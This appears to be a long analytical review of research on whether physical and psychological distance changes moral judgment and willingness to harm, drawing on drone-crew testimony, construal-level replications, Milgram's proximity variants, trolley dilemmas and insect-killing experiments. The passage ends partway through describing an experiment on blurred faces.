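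Grayson thinks drone strikes are made possible by faith in "visual omniscience", the belief that "one can clearly see all that needs to be seen" at the decisive moment. Many video games give the player a complete view, and some mark friends and enemies with symbols. A drone's video looks complete but isn't, and it has no such markers. A sharper picture could therefore make things worse if it increased a crew's confidence more than its knowledge.

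The 2021 Kabul strike, a mistake made after long surveillance, fits this description. But Grayson goes too far in calling this faith necessary for the use of force. Wartime bomber crews dropped their bombs knowing they could not see the people below, and when soldiers are dying, a drone crew may fire even though it admits its view is poor. His argument applies best to strikes where nobody is in a hurry and everyone feels sure. Researchers could test it by asking crews how certain they are of what they see, and checking whether better cameras improve their accuracy as much as their confidence.

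### Whom the crew can hear

Drone crews often say they are only eighteen inches from the battlefield, the distance from their eyes to the screen. Fitzsimmons and Sangha quote an operator who used this figure as evidence that crews are close to the people they kill. In *From a View to a Kill*, Gregory (2011) asks whom the crews feel close to. An officer at Creech used the same figure when talking about an American soldier calling for help over the radio, and about "trying everything in your capability to get that person out of trouble". When Martin wrote that he "knew people down there", he meant American soldiers and marines.

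Gregory concludes that the closeness is selective. *Drone geographies* attributes this selectivity partly to how the equipment works. Friendly troops can answer a crew over the radio and in chat rooms, whereas the Afghans on the screen do not know who is watching. Colonel Hernando Ortega, an Air Force medical officer, made a similar point in a 2012 lecture quoted in Geographical Imaginations. He said soldiers' "band of brothers" now extended across the network, because crews knew the men on the ground from daily contact. When something went wrong for those men, he said, crews asked themselves what more they could have done.

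This loyalty can affect what a crew believes it is seeing. Grossman had argued that feeling accountable to comrades helps soldiers overcome their resistance to killing. Gregory applies this to crews supporting a patrol under fire, and argues that they become readier to see strangers as fighters. His main example is the February 2010 convoy attack, in which he thinks the crew saw civilians as combatants because it identified with a Special Forces team. Human Rights Watch had offered another explanation for civilian deaths in such emergencies: there is less time to check who is there. Gregory accepts that explanation and adds loyalty to it. The effects of loyalty and time pressure are hard to separate, because a patrol under fire creates both.

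Gregory overstates how alien the people on the ground are to the crews. Martin also wrote, in a passage Gregory himself quotes, that the deaths of the two boys on the bicycle "lost none of [their] impact" for being on a screen. Simmo was distressed about a prisoner he could not speak to. The evidence better supports the narrower view that crews can care about both soldiers and strangers, but that soldiers can ask for help and have a stronger claim on the crew when the two conflict.

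*Drone geographies* also includes testimony suggesting that a feeling of presence does not always produce concern. A sensor operator told the artist Omer Fast that over the first six to twelve months, he felt more and more as if he were actually there, but that over the same period "you become emotionally distant". Another officer, who had watched targets play with their dogs and do their laundry, said that war "somehow becomes personal". In a different interview, he described this as seriousness rather than an emotional connection. However many children the man had, he said, "I am tasked to strike this individual". He had noticed the family and expected the strike to hurt them, but he treated his orders as decisive.

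### Killing as office work

In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* (2013), Peter Asaro examines those orders as part of a workplace. He argues that the military has broken drone work into small, supervised tasks, using management methods that go back to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of dividing factory work into standard steps. He also argues that it has divided the decision to kill in the same way, among people whom the chain of command designates as responsible. According to Gregory, keeping one Predator or Reaper patrol going around 2011 took 185 people, of whom 43 worked at Creech and 83 processed and distributed what the aircraft collected. In *24/7*, a dissertation based on fourteen months of fieldwork, M. C. Elish also treats drone operations as divided labour.

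This resembles Bandura's diffusion of responsibility, but Asaro does not think that crews have switched off their consciences. In his conclusion, which Geographical Imaginations reproduces, he says that they are "very much aware of the reality of their actions". They are less aware of how much they interpret. Someone has to decide whether a figure on the screen is a civilian or an insurgent, often from the way he moves or what he seems to be carrying, and by the time the missile is ready that decision can look like a fact.

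Asaro connects these interpretations to the few things a crew can do. A drone crew can only watch and choose whether to kill, while a soldier on the ground can bandage a wounded man or help push a stalled car. He concludes that crews sort people into friends, enemies and potential enemies because they cannot meaningfully act on any other category.

That overstates the case, because crews also warn patrols, follow vehicles and ask for more time. But none of these actions lets them help a stranger, so the idea is worth testing. An air force could let some crews speak to people on the ground or send them medical help, then compare how those crews and others describe the people they watch.

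An institution can also direct attention towards civilians. Blair and House describe squadrons that treated a strike with no civilian casualties as the highest mark of skill, so crews took pride in waiting hours for a safe shot. If attention follows the task, such a standard could protect even people a crew barely knows, but that protection could disappear if commanders started to reward speed.

### Where the predictions differ

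Testimony alone is unlikely to settle this, because each side can quote crew members. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019), in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, point out that only a handful of pilots and sensor operators had spoken openly, and that security rules prevent crews from discussing the details of their work. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou suspects that talk of traumatised crews began as a response to the PlayStation accusation, to give drones "a veneer of humanity". Gregory replies on his blog that even if Chamayou is right and most crews are calm, they may still take their responsibilities seriously.

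Conduct would be better evidence. None of these writers sets out predictions side by side, so the ones below are inferences from their arguments.

| What changes | If screens hide harm | If cameras bring crews close | If orders and loyalties steer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper video | Crews grow more reluctant, but remain less so than a fighter at the scene | Crews grow more distressed and perhaps more reluctant, and may match a fighter at the scene | Crews see more of what they are looking for, and may grow surer of a wrong judgement |
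| Longer watching | Little changes unless the crew also sees suffering | Attachment grows, and killing hurts more unless the crew learns that the target is cruel | Crews looking for threats find more signs of them; crews looking for civilians find more civilians |
| Danger to friendly troops | Little changes, because the troops are far away too | Crews want to protect troops they can see clearly | Crews strike sooner and more readily see strangers as threats |
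| Danger to civilians | Little changes, for the same reason | Crews protect civilians as readily as troops they know equally well | Civilians count for less than troops unless someone's task is to look for them |

The first row includes the word "perhaps" because those who think cameras bring crews close disagree about whether sharper video makes crews more reluctant to kill. Fitzsimmons and Sangha expect it to cause more distress but no extra reluctance, whereas the cases of Lee's two interviewees who stopped killing suggest that it can cause both.

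Sharper video is also a poor way to test whether screens hide harm from operators or bring them close to it. Under both views, we would expect operators to be more reluctant to cause harm when the picture improves, and the disagreement is mostly about how much today's cameras already show. Sharper video is a better test of Grayson's argument. If it made mistaken strikes rarer without making crews overconfident, he would probably be wrong about the danger.

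Comparing long and short surveillance can't easily isolate the effect of attachment, because crews tend to watch longest when they are following a named person and nobody is in immediate danger. They might kill fewer civilians after a long watch simply because they had time to wait until that person was alone. To show that attachment made the difference, researchers would need to find crews holding back when waiting offered no tactical advantage.

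The views differ most clearly in what they predict when friendly troops are in danger. Suppose a crew has spent a week watching a farmer and his children, and a patrol it has known for ten minutes reports gunfire from his field. If attachment comes from long and clear observation, the crew should look hard for signs that the farmer is innocent. If loyalty steers attention, the week of watching may matter little once the crew hears a frightened voice on the radio, and the crew may mistake the farmer's hoe for a rifle. If distance numbs people to everyone far away, neither the farmer nor the patrol should affect the crew much.

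Haste would still complicate the result, but Blair and House mention a situation that could help to separate its effect from that of loyalty. Crews sometimes support an allied force that they neither like nor trust. Its soldiers can come under fire as suddenly as Americans, so the crew has equally little time to check for civilians. Crews should make as many mistakes on behalf of these allies as on behalf of their own troops if haste alone explains the mistakes, and fewer if loyalty contributes.

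## Whether distance by itself changes moral judgment

Besides being farther away, a drone crew sees more than a soldier at the scene, hears less, faces no danger and follows different procedures, so researchers cannot learn the effect of distance alone from its conduct. Psychologists have tried to isolate distance by asking people about invented cases, because they can then change how far away the victim is and keep everything else as similar as possible. Most of these cases involve drowning children, runaway trains or private scandals, not missile strikes. Participants only give an opinion about these cases, whereas in some other experiments they do the harm themselves.

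### Whether distance ought to matter

Philosophers debated whether distance affects our moral duties long before armed drones existed. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. He said the same person must also help a starving stranger thousands of miles away if he can do so with a similar sacrifice. Singer granted that people are more likely to help someone nearby, but denied that nearness gives them more reason to help. Frances Kamm replied that nearness might matter. She compared pairs of cases that seemed to differ only in distance, and thought the duty to rescue was stronger when the victim was close.

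Surveys can test what Kamm and Singer assume about ordinary reactions, but they cannot settle what people ought to do, since most people may be wrong. Kamm's evidence is that the near case and the far case strike us differently. If something other than distance causes that difference, it does not support her view. Singer's principle would be unaffected, but he would need another explanation for why people who would jump into a pond to save a child do not send money abroad.

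### Taking out the confounds

In one of Kamm's cases, a traveller in a foreign country walks past a pond and sees many children drowning. Nobody else can help. She can save one child by putting $500 into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. In the matching case, the traveller alone knows that children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and she can save one by putting $500 into the same kind of machine. The cost, the certainty of success and the absence of other helpers are the same in both cases, but the traveller sees the children only in the first.

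In studies of distance, a confound is another difference that changes along with distance and may be what people are really reacting to. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann name three in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). We usually learn about nearby suffering more directly, by seeing or hearing it ourselves. People near us more often belong to our own group. We can also usually do more for them, because help sent far away may arrive late or get lost.

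Four versions of Kamm's example can separate the effect of sight from that of distance. The traveller sees children in a pond beside her, hears about them by telephone when the pond is just behind a wall, hears about them by telephone when it is a thousand miles away, or watches that distant pond live on a screen. If distance matters by itself, people should think she has a weaker duty towards the distant children even when she can see them equally well. If sight matters, the live picture should offset much of the effect of distance.

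Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments designed to remove such confounds, and distance did not affect how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help in any of them. An experiment can miss an effect because it is too small, so they also used Bayesian statistics, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect" and can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect.

The traveller watching a distant pond on a screen is in much the same position as a Reaper crew. If the result also applies to the crew, the thousands of miles between Nevada and the target matter less than what the video shows and whom the crew thinks of as its own people. That would fit both Lee's emphasis on the video and Gregory's on loyalty, and it would count against Grossman's diagram if we read the diagram as a claim about physical distance.

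Nagel and Waldmann's finding may not fully apply to killing from a distance, because they asked about a duty to help. Someone could believe he has the same duty to save a distant child as a near one, and still find it easier to kill a distant man than a near one. Most people treat killing and failing to rescue as different kinds of wrong, and distance could affect how they judge one but not the other.

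### A distant helper with a machine nearby

When someone acts through a remote-controlled device, the person's distance from the victim can differ from the device's. Kamm imagined someone with arms long enough to reach a drowning child on the other side of a country. Nagel and Waldmann took up the idea in *On Having Very Long Arms* (2016), which deals with people who are far from the victims but have some means of helping them.

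Nagel and Waldmann found that people judged the obligation to help stronger when the means of helping were near the victims, even though the helper was always far away. In an invented example with the same structure, a man in Berlin owns a remote-controlled lifeboat, and swimmers are drowning off the coast of Chile. The boat is moored either beside the swimmers or in Hamburg, and the man is equally far from them in both cases.

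They then ran and pooled 20 experiments to find out why. One reason was that people assumed help from nearby would work better. This is the efficacy confound again, and the assumption is reasonable for a lifeboat. People also saw the helper as more personally involved when his equipment was there. This is harder to explain by expected results, and it suggests that a machine can bring its owner morally closer to a place even if he has never been there.

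By this reasoning, people should expect more help from a drone crew whose aircraft is circling above a wounded man than from a crew whose aircraft is still on the ground. But a Reaper can do little except watch and shoot. If people's sense of obligation depends on what the device can do for the victim, the crew has little reason to feel that they ought to help, however close the aircraft flies. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments were about helping, so they don't show whether people also blame a distant attacker more when his weapon is close to the victim.

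### Construal-level theory and its moral prediction

Construal-level theory, the idea that people think more abstractly about distant things, suggests why distance by itself might change moral judgment. A guest thinking about a wedding a year away pictures well-dressed people and the celebration of a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. According to the theory, every kind of psychological distance should produce the same shift towards purposes and general features.

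Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope derived a moral prediction from this in 2008. Because moral principles are abstract and excuses are usually details, people judging a distant act should give more weight to the principle and less to the excuse. In one of their cases, a brother and sister have sex, but use birth control and agree to do it only once. People who imagine this happening next year should focus more on the incest and less on the precautions than people who imagine it happening tomorrow. Eyal and colleagues reported four experiments that fitted the prediction. People condemned distant wrongs more harshly and gave more credit for distant good deeds that had a selfish side.

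Eyal and colleagues expect distance to make a wrong seem worse, whereas the usual worry about drones is that distance makes a killing seem less serious. The two views can be reconciled, but only by making the theory less informative. "Do not kill" and "protect the innocent from terrorists" are both abstract principles. A crew that thinks more abstractly about a strike might dwell on either one, and we cannot tell from the theory which.

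Gong and Medin (2012) soon found evidence against this prediction. They first tried to change how abstractly students were thinking, without varying distance. They asked some students why they should improve their health, then why that reason mattered, and so on, which is supposed to make people think abstractly. They asked others how they would improve their health, step by step. The students then judged moral violations, most of them taken from the earlier experiments. Those who had been thinking concretely judged more harshly, the opposite of what Eyal and colleagues would expect. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original distance experiments and again got the opposite result.

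Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to resolve the conflict in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. Working in Belgrade, they repeated three of Eyal and colleagues' experiments and one of Gong and Medin's, using materials supplied by both teams. They registered their plan in advance and used larger samples than the originals in all four studies. They also pooled their data with data from the earlier laboratories.

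| What varied | What people judged | Belgrade sample | Result in Belgrade | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act happens tomorrow or next year | Wrongs | 116 | No difference | No difference (210 people) |
| One's own viewpoint or another person's | Wrongs | 105 | Harsher from the other person's viewpoint | The same (145 people) |
| The act happens tomorrow or next year | Good deeds | 84 | No difference | No difference (131 people) |
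| Thinking about "how" or "why" | Wrongs | 48 | Harsher after "how" | The same (163 people) |

Eyal and colleagues were right about social distance, wrong or at least unsupported about time, and apparently wrong about abstraction. The strength of the evidence varies. In the first study, the Bayesian comparison favoured no effect by only 1.12 to 1, so the data fitted both possibilities almost equally well. For good deeds, it favoured no effect by about 3 to 1. The social result was much clearer, at about 14 to 1 in favour of a real difference. Evidence for the reversal after "how" questions was weak in Belgrade, at less than 3 to 1, though the reversal also appeared in the pooled data.

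Even the clear result may have little to do with abstraction. To create social distance, the researchers asked some participants to take the viewpoint of a specific person they knew, and others to focus on their own thoughts and feelings. The average wrongness rating was 3.91 out of 5 from the other person's viewpoint and 3.47 from the participant's own. People may simply judge an act less harshly when they imagine doing it themselves, as they do with their own broken promises.

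The first study's results also differed by country. People in the Israeli laboratory judged wrongs set next year more harshly, as predicted, people in the American one judged them less harshly, and in Belgrade the date made no difference. Culture or translation could explain these differences, but chance is also a plausible explanation because the Israeli and American samples had only 58 and 36 people.

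The four experiments varied time, social viewpoint and frame of mind, but not physical distance. According to construal-level theory, these factors and physical distance all work through abstraction. Researchers can test that claim without asking participants any moral questions.

### A test with 11,775 people

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether psychological distance affects how abstractly people think. Researchers at 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments, on distance in time, distance in space, social distance or likelihood. In each experiment, some people considered something close and others something distant.

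All four experiments used the same questionnaire, the Behavior Identification Form. It names an everyday action and offers two descriptions, one of how a person does it and one of why. For example, "locking a door" can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". If distance makes people think abstractly, they should choose "securing the house" more often for distant events.

The experiments on time and space closely repeated two of the theory's founding studies, by Liberman and Trope (1998) and by Fujita and colleagues (2006). The team found no suitable study to copy for social distance or likelihood, so it adapted the same basic design. The results below are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

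| Kind of distance | Participants | Original effect | New effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | 2,926 | None to compare | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | None to compare | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

The first result fell from an effect of 0.92 to 0.08. With an effect of 0.92, a random person from the distant group would score as a more abstract thinker than a random person from the near group about 74 times in 100, if scores follow a bell curve. With an effect of 0.08, this would happen about 52 times in 100, barely more often than chance. For physical distance, the expected figure falls from about 65 to 51.

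The social result was the largest of the four and the opposite of what was predicted, with people describing the actions of distant others more concretely. A flaw in the questionnaire seems to explain this. In pretests, the team found that the paired descriptions differed in positivity as well as abstractness. Probably the abstract description was often the more flattering one, and people preferred flattering descriptions for those close to them. When the team controlled for positivity, the social effect shrank to 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07.

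Calderon and colleagues chose their studies in a way that, if anything, favoured the theory. They started with 106 possible experiments and dropped any that other researchers had already failed to replicate. They also pretested five measures of abstraction on computers and kept the only one that worked as intended. An earlier review by Soderberg and colleagues (2015) had found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. But when Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those data and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect was close to zero. They also found that published studies reported positive results far more often than their average statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) would predict. The few earlier attempts to replicate the theory's findings had given mixed results.

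Defenders of the theory could object that reading about a distant event on a questionnaire does not make it feel distant. That may be true, but it would apply equally to the original experiments, which used the same sort of instructions and reported large effects. A better objection is that the questionnaire measures only one kind of abstraction, the preference for purposes over methods, and that most participants were young (their average age was 21.6). A bomber pilot, for example, might think abstractly in a way the questionnaire does not measure.

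The multilab test undermines one explanation of how distance could influence moral judgment, but it contained no moral questions, so it does not show that distance has no influence. Someone who argues that drone crews think of people as abstractions because those people are far away can no longer cite construal-level theory as support. Crews might still think of people this way for other reasons, such as blurry video or the vocabulary of a briefing.

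### Sacrificing one person to save several

Experiments on sacrificial dilemmas suggest that distance may affect moral judgment. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge and into its path. Most people refuse to push him. Far more are willing to kill one person to save five by pulling a lever that diverts the train. Distance could explain this, but so could the difference between pushing a man and pulling a lever.

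Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, using interactive videos that show the scene through the participant's own eyes. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes the procedure in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, an article for the news site PsyPost. In the first study, 261 people chose whether to let five people die or kill one by pushing him, shooting him or pulling a lever that opened a trapdoor. The further the method put participants from him, the more willing they were to kill and the less guilt, shame and regret they reported.

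That study still mixes distance with method, since a gun differs from a push in more than range. Each participant also faced all three scenarios, according to the summary of an earlier conference presentation of the study by Alfeo and colleagues, *Emotional Dynamics in Moral Decision-Making* (2024). People who see the versions one after another can work out what the researchers are changing, and may answer more consistently than if they had seen only one.

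The second study comes closer to isolating distance, because its 46 participants always pulled a lever and only the visual distance to the victim changed. According to Kara-Yakoubian, people were again more willing to sacrifice the victim when he was further away. The claim in the paper's abstract is narrower, that large differences in perceived distance affected choices but minor ones did not. With so few participants, it would be easy to miss a small effect or overestimate a large one.

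Brustman and Horton (2022) got a similar result in *Up Close & Personal* with modified versions of such dilemmas. People found killing one person to save many less acceptable when the dilemma seemed psychologically close. Brustman and Horton read this as partial support for construal-level theory, presumably because saving the most lives is the more abstract goal. But "do not kill" is abstract too, and Eyal and colleagues would expect people to apply it more strictly from afar. Since the theory can accommodate either result, this finding does not support it much.

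These findings don't necessarily conflict with Nagel and Waldmann's. When a victim in a video moves away, he usually becomes smaller and his face becomes harder to read. So the second study held the action constant but probably not how well people could see the victim, which is the first confound Nagel and Waldmann tried to remove. A better test would show everyone the same close-up of the victim, and tell half of them that he is ten metres away and the other half that he is on another continent. If the second group were more willing to kill him, distance itself would be the likely reason. A sniper and a sensor operator differ in roughly this way, since both see a magnified image of the target but the sensor operator is much farther away.

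It is also unclear whether the people who sacrificed the distant man cared less about harm. They may have felt less for him or found it easier to remember the five others, and either would lead to the same choice. Kara-Yakoubian reports that people felt more strongly about the option they had rejected than the one they had chosen, and suggests that they picked whichever would distress them less. Since they rated their feelings after choosing, they may also have been justifying their decision. A commander weighing one bystander against a patrol faces a similar choice, and being less upset by the bystander's death could make him either fairer to the patrol or careless with the bystander.

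### When the suffering comes first

All of these experiments treat distance as the cause and the judgment as the effect. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse in *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality*. They started from just-world theory, the psychologist Melvin Lerner's idea that people need to believe everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent person's suffering threatens this belief. People can protect it by blaming the victim or, more subtly, by treating the victim as part of a different world from their own.

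In the first of the 12 studies, 101 people in Britain read short stories in which someone met with a deserved or an undeserved misfortune. They then placed a marker labelled "You" on a flat space containing the victim's name, putting it closer if they thought they shared the victim's values. People put themselves further from victims who had not deserved what happened. Later studies found that this distancing did not depend on blaming the victims or thinking badly of them. The effect depended on the victim's innocence, so people were not simply avoiding anything unpleasant.

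Dawtry and colleagues also found an effect in the usual direction, from distance to moral judgment. When they placed a person's name close to "You", participants judged the same misfortune as more unjust than when the name was further away. So a sense of injustice can create distance, but distance can also weaken the sense of injustice.

Here, however, distance means the gap between two labels on a screen, and participants took a small gap to mean that two people were alike. This resembles Nagel and Waldmann's confound of group membership, so it gives no reason to think that physical distance matters. It also does not undermine the experiments in which researchers set the victim's distance, since participants' feelings could not have changed that distance.

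Killing may also make people feel distant, which matters when interpreting their testimony. The sensor operator who told Omer Fast that he had become "emotionally distant" over his first months may have been describing an effect of the killing rather than a condition that made it easy. Asking him once how distant he felt could not show which came first, but asking him repeatedly, starting before his first strike, might. If Dawtry and colleagues' result extends to people who cause the suffering themselves, which they did not test, crews would distance themselves emotionally more from civilians they kill by mistake than from fighters they think deserved it.

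## Whether people harm more readily through a device

Some researchers have measured what people do to a distant victim as well as what they think. They put a machine or a screen between the participant and the victim, change how much the participant can see, hear or touch, and count how many participants go through with the harm. The victims have been an actor, insects, computer-generated soldiers and strangers who stood to lose less than a dollar.

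### Bringing the victim closer

The oldest of these experiments are the obedience studies that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962 and described in *Obedience to Authority*. A volunteer plays the "teacher" in what he believes is a study of memory. He watches the experimenter strap another man, the "learner", into a chair in the next room, then sits at a panel of thirty switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher is to punish each wrong answer with a shock 15 volts stronger than the last. The learner is an actor and feels nothing, but he grunts at 75 volts, demands to leave at 150 and screams at 285. If the teacher hesitates, the experimenter tells him to go on.

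In four versions, Milgram gave the teacher more and more contact with the learner. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results.

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) | |
| Next room, protesting and screaming | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | The teacher hears him, at the same distance |
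| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) | The teacher is close to him and sees him |
| Same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) | The teacher touches him and uses his own strength |

Obedience fell by more than half from the top row to the bottom, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of fourteen people. But distance was only part of what changed. The learner was in the same room whether he was silent or screaming, and hearing his screams stopped just one more person. This is weak evidence against the concern that drone crews harm more readily because they hear nothing from the ground.

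The biggest drop in obedience came when the learner moved into the teacher's room. This brought him closer, but it also meant that the teacher "watched as he was shocked", as Scientific American puts it. Milgram could have separated the effects of distance and sight by leaving the learner next door and showing him on a television, but none of his versions did this. The drop of nine people is also borderline by the usual statistical tests, since each group had only forty members.

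The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb raised two more problems in an interview with Medical Xpress (2024). Milgram compared versions he had run as separate experiments at different times, and he used only men. Grzyb and his colleagues have designed a single experiment that would vary the layout of the room and could show whether physical distance was responsible. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that people still obey. Of 40 participants who only checked the learner's answers, as Milgram's "teachers" did, 36 pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts, but that experiment did not vary the learner's distance.

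Milgram (1963) reported that in the most remote version, some people sweated heavily, trembled and stuttered, and a few had fits of laughter they could not control. They were upset even without hearing a scream, yet 26 of the 40 participants went to the end. Distance may have made it easier for them to continue, but they still realised what they were doing.

### Who gives the order and who presses the switch

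Milgram ran nineteen other versions of the experiment, nearly all with the learner in the next room and within earshot. Their results show how much obedience can vary even when the learner's location stays the same.

When teachers could choose the strength of each shock themselves, only 1 in 40 went to 450 volts, compared with 25 in 40 under orders. The same wall separated teacher and learner in both versions, so the result counts against the idea that distance alone makes people cruel. In these experiments, distance seems to have weakened a reason to refuse without giving anyone a reason to hurt the learner.

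The experimenter's distance mattered too. When he left the room after explaining the task, 9 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock. When he left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did. A Reaper crew is far from its target and often far from the commander who approves the strike, so the same network that weakens the victim's influence on the crew could also weaken the commander's. The comparison isn't exact, because an air force can punish disobedience and Milgram's experimenter could not.

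Obedience was highest when somebody else pressed the switch. The participant read out the word pairs while an actor posing as another volunteer gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Drone work divides the task in a similar way, so this setup probably resembles the role of an image analyst or an intelligence coordinator more closely than the pilot's. But the actor also kept going without complaint, and that example may have influenced the participant as much as not having to give the shocks did.

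Only 3 of 20 participants continued to the final shock when the learner was a friend or relative. A wall and two metres of corridor separated participants from friends and strangers alike, but they harmed strangers more readily.

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, to find out which of these influences still had an effect when analysed together. The victim's closeness did, as did his relationship to the teacher, the experimenter's absence and having someone else give the shocks. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the proximity results. It doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of sight or touch, because they scored the four rows of the table as equal steps on one scale of proximity.

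Milgram thought people carried on because they became absorbed in doing the job well, reading the word pairs "with exquisite articulation", and left the moral question to the experimenter. A sensor operator holding a laser on a moving car has a far more demanding job to become absorbed in. Milgram also argued that obedient people come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), that explanation has become less and less convincing, though the counts of how many people carried on do not depend on it.

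### Hands, poles and switches

A teacher who forces a man's hand onto a metal plate is close to him, touches him and pushes with his own muscles. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) separated these three factors. It measured opinions rather than actions, but varied the device more carefully than any earlier study had. In New York and Boston, 468 people each read one version of the footbridge dilemma and rated, on a nine-point scale, how acceptable it would be for a bystander called Joe to sacrifice the man on the bridge.

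| How Joe makes the man fall | People | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | 154 | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 160 | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch some way off | 82 | 5.02 |

Whether the agent used a pole or a switch made a difference, but touching the man or standing close to him made no reliable difference. Greene and colleagues call this factor "personal force", meaning that the force that strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. A pole transmits that force, whereas the switch lets gravity act instead. They found the same pattern among 91 people recruited online, who judged a man for removing a passenger to lighten a speedboat. Pushing the passenger off with an oar seemed about as bad as using bare hands (2.33 and 2.28 out of 7), and accelerating so that he fell off the back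 seemed less bad (3.3).

The study cannot rule out a small effect of distance. Given the uncertainty in the two switch ratings, people could be about half a point more tolerant of the distant switch, although on average they were slightly less tolerant of it. Joe's distant switch was also only a short walk from the bridge, and everyone saw the same kind of simple diagram. Alfeo and colleagues, who showed the victim from a first-person view, did find that large changes in visual distance mattered.

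Greene and colleagues point out that firing a gun involves no personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet. If they are right, Grossman's curve should have a step separating knives and bayonets from weapons with a trigger, instead of a steady slope. A rifleman at fifty metres would have lost the inhibition tied to personal force just as completely as a Reaper pilot in Nevada. But personal force can't be the whole explanation, because people react badly to firing even a fake gun at someone, as Greene (2016) concedes in *Solving the Trolley Problem*.

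Personal force also mattered only when Joe meant to use it on the victim. In a later experiment, a man on a narrow footbridge stands between Joe and a switch that would save five others. People gave an average rating of 4.98 if Joe shoved the man off to get past, but 6.25 if he ran for the switch and knocked the man off on the way. The second rating was no lower than those for cases where Joe killed someone by diverting the trolley, without touching him. Drone crews intend to kill their targets, but they usually kill bystanders as a side effect. If this pattern applies to them, killing with a trigger instead of a bayonet should make it easier for them to accept a target's death, but make little difference to how they judge a bystander's death.

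### Killing ladybugs over a video link

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, wanted to know whether acting through a remote link changes what people do. He began planning his study in 2009, as news about drones became more common. He needed an animal that students would be reluctant to kill but that an ethics board would let them kill, or appear to kill. He chose ladybugs because people like them.

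Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which an assistant showed 317 students a black box with a conveyor belt that carried ladybugs into a grinder. Each student had ten ladybugs in clear capsules and had to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine properly, but could kill all ten. The grinder was a convincing fake. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others ran it from another room, watching and listening over a video link. Half of the remote students believed the machine was fairly close, and the other half believed it was across the country. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) gives the distant location as Virginia.

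The remote students killed more ladybugs than those in the room. Believing that the machine was in Virginia made no significant difference, which surprised Rutchick. This result agrees with what Nagel and Waldmann found about the duty to help. Neither article gives the averages, so it is unclear whether the remote students killed one extra ladybug on average or several.

This is the best direct evidence that a video link can weaken restraint. Nobody ordered the students to go beyond two, so the extra ladybugs were their own choice. The remote students could also see and hear the grinder, so hidden suffering can't fully explain the result. Rutchick and his colleagues attribute it to "psychological remoteness", but that term mostly names the effect rather than explaining it. A small, flat picture may have been less upsetting than a grinder two feet away. Some students may also have doubted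 that what they saw over the link was real. Researchers could narrow this down by seating people next to the machine but showing it to them only on a monitor. The picture would be responsible if these people killed as many ladybugs as the students in another room, and physical distance would be responsible if they killed as few as the students who saw the grinder directly.

According to CSUN Today, students who killed more ladybugs reported fewer negative emotions. They may have killed more because it bothered them less, or it may have bothered them less as they went on. An earlier experiment by Martens and Kosloff, described in The Psychologist, supports the second explanation. Participants put woodlice into an "exterminator" in two 12-second rounds. Those who thought the killing was real put in an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second, while those who knew it was a simulation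 put in about 5.5 both times. So people who thought the woodlice would die held back at first, but hardly at all by the second round. This experiment did not vary distance, but a drone crew that strikes often might lose some of its reluctance through repetition, however clear its video is.

Rutchick's group also questioned participants several weeks after an insect-killing task (Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues, 2017). Participants remembered killing fewer insects than they had, and being more troubled than they had said they were at the time. Later interviews alone would have made them seem more reluctant than they were, which is a reason to be cautious about drone crews' recollections.

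### What the picture leaves out

Rutchick changed several things at once when he moved people out of the room. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023), Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe three online experiments, with about 200 people each, in which they changed only how partners' faces looked. Participants divided two dollars between themselves and a partner, and the researchers actually paid out one of these decisions. Some partners' faces were clear, and a filter had turned others into a grid of coloured squares.

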